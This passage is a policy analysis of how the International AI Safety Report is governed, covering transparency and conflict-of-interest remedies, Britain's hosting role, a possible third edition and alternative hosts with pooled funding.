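The critics and their publisher disclosed connections of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press has received money from the Omidyar Network.

### The five remedies applied to the AI report

Tucker and colleagues proposed five changes to the UN panel. The British-hosted report already partly satisfies some of these proposals, and falls furthest short on the one about structure.

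The panel should publish its method for weighing evidence, ranking priorities and settling disagreements. The AI report's 2024 rules give a reasonably good account of how to settle disagreements, but they don't explain how to choose topics. A few pages on why the 2026 edition kept AI companions as a topic and dropped privacy would help a lot.

The AI report could publish a record of its deliberations, including summaries of meetings, evidence submissions and replies to feedback. It currently publishes none of these. The advisory panel, companies and civil society groups listed in the 2026 edition make up about 80 reviewers, not counting informal ones, so the work would be manageable. Some officials would be more guarded if they knew their comments would be published, and companies might share less about unreleased models. Bengio's office could remove commercial secrets and publish the rest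 after six months.

The AI report has made disagreement visible by printing Ireland's objections in the interim report and describing disputes among experts in both full editions. Tucker and colleagues also want calibrated language, in which words have fixed meanings. At the IPCC, for example, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. The AI report has mostly used ordinary words. When "modest advancement" in the capabilities relevant to loss of control became "early signs", readers could not tell how far the new wording reflected a change in the evidence. A fixed scale would have made it harder to soften a finding without readers noticing.

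Tucker and colleagues want full declarations of interests from every member, details of all funding, and a standing committee that can make people step aside. Britain has been more open about money than the UN panel, because procurement law required DSIT to publish the value of the Mila contracts. The AI report is no more open than the UN panel about personal interests. By contrast, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports.

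A committee would have been useful in 2025, when Bengio's LawZero was seeking money from a fund run by AISI. It could have decided that someone other than Bengio should have the final say on passages about AISI's research, or that a sentence of disclosure was enough. Confidential forms like the IPCC's would have given the committee enough information to decide, but they would not have informed readers.

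The fifth remedy is structural separation, which means pooling the funding so that no government's money is tied to a particular output, and putting a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat. The AI report has neither. By DSIT's own account, AISI hosted the secretariat and needed the contract with Mila, so it was, in effect, also the customer.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also has policy ambitions. In an advertisement for a new director, it described its next phase as turning technical skill into "lasting international influence", including over how countries govern AI. That is a respectable aim for a government institute, but it gives AISI an interest in which policies an influential international report makes seem necessary, even if the report is not allowed to recommend them.

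Unlike the UN office, AISI also depends on industry. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that it relies on the goodwill of the leading developers for access to their models. They otherwise rate the institute highly, crediting it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. But staff who need a developer's continued cooperation have a reason to avoid annoying it, and some of their colleagues coordinate edits to the International AI Safety Report, which covers that developer's products.

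A simple firewall could consist of a separate manager, mailbox and files for the secretariat, and a rule against briefing ministers on drafts before the panel had seen them. This would cost little, and Britain could do it without finding another host.

The UN panel already elects its own chair, so none of the five remedies deals with how a chair is appointed. Even if Bengio's team adopted all five, Britain would still have the power to appoint the AI report's chair. The advisory panel could elect the chair instead, but more than half of its members have been officials, so it might be better to let the senior advisers or a group of national science academies choose.

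### The promise of a permanent home

Britain agreed with the participating countries to supply the report's secretariat until there was a "suitable long-term international home", according to the page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Clara Chappaz, the French minister, said in the January 2025 press release that the work must continue "in the long term in the general interest".

The promise set no deadline and did not define "suitable" or specify who had to agree. It covered the secretariat indefinitely but Bengio's chairmanship only for 2025, and it did not mention paying the writers. Britain could therefore keep the promise by maintaining a secretariat that had no Chair and no report to edit. It could also remain host for ten years if nobody agreed on an alternative.

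Britain continued to host the report after the UN created its panel in August 2025, though the panel looked like the obvious candidate to take over. After the Indian summit in February 2026, Lloyd told Parliament that "the UK is secretariat" to the report.

Ministers have said little about the report since then. When the Lords debated the global governance of AI on 23 June, Lloyd listed the summits, the G7, the UN and the national institutes as places where Britain was cooperating, but left out the report. Ministers often leave things out of short answers, so the omission is only weak evidence that Britain has lost interest.

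### Whether there will be a third edition

It is unclear whether a third edition is under way. There seems to be no public record of a Chair, budget or date for one.

A full edition could still come out in 2027. On the timetable of the 2026 report, writers on an edition for February 2027 would have started by June 2026. But every full edition has come out shortly before an AI summit, and Switzerland is due to host the next one in 2027. If that summit is in the middle of the year, a team that began in the autumn of 2026 could finish in time. Burnham's plans for the G20 also give Britain a new reason to want an authoritative review of severe risks.

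It is unclear whether Bengio would be available to chair a third edition. Digital Watch recorded that he committed in Delhi to further reports, but that commitment was not a promise to chair another British-hosted edition. Eleven days later he took on responsibility for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which plans its next annual report for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. If he also chaired a third edition, he would be responsible for two international assessments within a few months of each other, and would work with several of the same colleagues on both.

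No published agreement defines how the United Nations panel and the International AI Safety Report relate, and neither project reports to the other. The United Nations says its panel fills gaps in existing work and contrasts it with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". That description does not fit the AI report well, since it has appeared several times, though it has never had secure funding beyond the next edition.

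### The choice of host

Speed used to be the best argument against moving the report to the UN, but the UN panel's first report has weakened it. Governments agreed to the idea of the panel in September 2024 and appointed its members 17 months later. Once the members had met, they published in four months, while Bengio's interim report took six. Their report was preliminary, and the panel could draw on the assessments that Bengio's team had already made. Even so, the slow work of setting up the panel is finished.

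Another objection is that the UN panel's mandate covers all non-military AI, from agriculture to child safety, so a detailed chapter on the limits of safety testing might shrink to a few paragraphs. Its reports also follow a diplomatic calendar that the panel does not control. Governments do not have to approve the reports now, but that may change. The IPCC shows how much governments want control over a scientific text once it affects expensive decisions, and AI is becoming more expensive every year.

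Having two reports is also somewhat useful, because if one described a risk more mildly than the other, outsiders could ask why. Bengio leads both, which weakens this check, so a third edition under a different Chair might be good for both projects, provided the new Chair was equally hard to intimidate.

Pouget and colleagues suggested three alternative hosts in 2024, each of which would solve a different part of the problem. The OECD has experienced staff and stable funding, but most of its members are rich countries, China is not a member, and it promotes its own AI principles. The network of AI safety institutes has the best technical knowledge, but it consists of government bodies and Britain coordinates it, so the change of host would be partly cosmetic. The International Science Council is non-governmental, so it is the best protected from ministers, but it would need to find the money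 elsewhere and might lose the access to governments that makes the report influential.

Pooled funding would help under any of these hosts, including Britain. If the 29 nations on the 2026 panel had split the £720,000 Mila contract equally, each would have paid about £25,000. If the full cost, including the secretariat, were twice as high, each would pay about £50,000, still a trivial sum for most of these governments. The project would then lose about 3% of its budget if one country withdrew, whereas at present it would lose all its known public funding if Britain did.

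Getting 29 finance ministries to pay on time would be difficult, and so would keeping them from asking for something in return. A government that contributes £25,000 may feel entitled to have its comments reflected in the text, and all 29 together could ask for the line-by-line approval that the AI report has so far avoided. The contributors would have to pay several years' money into a common fund in advance and agree in writing that it gave them no say over the wording, the scope or the choice of Chair.
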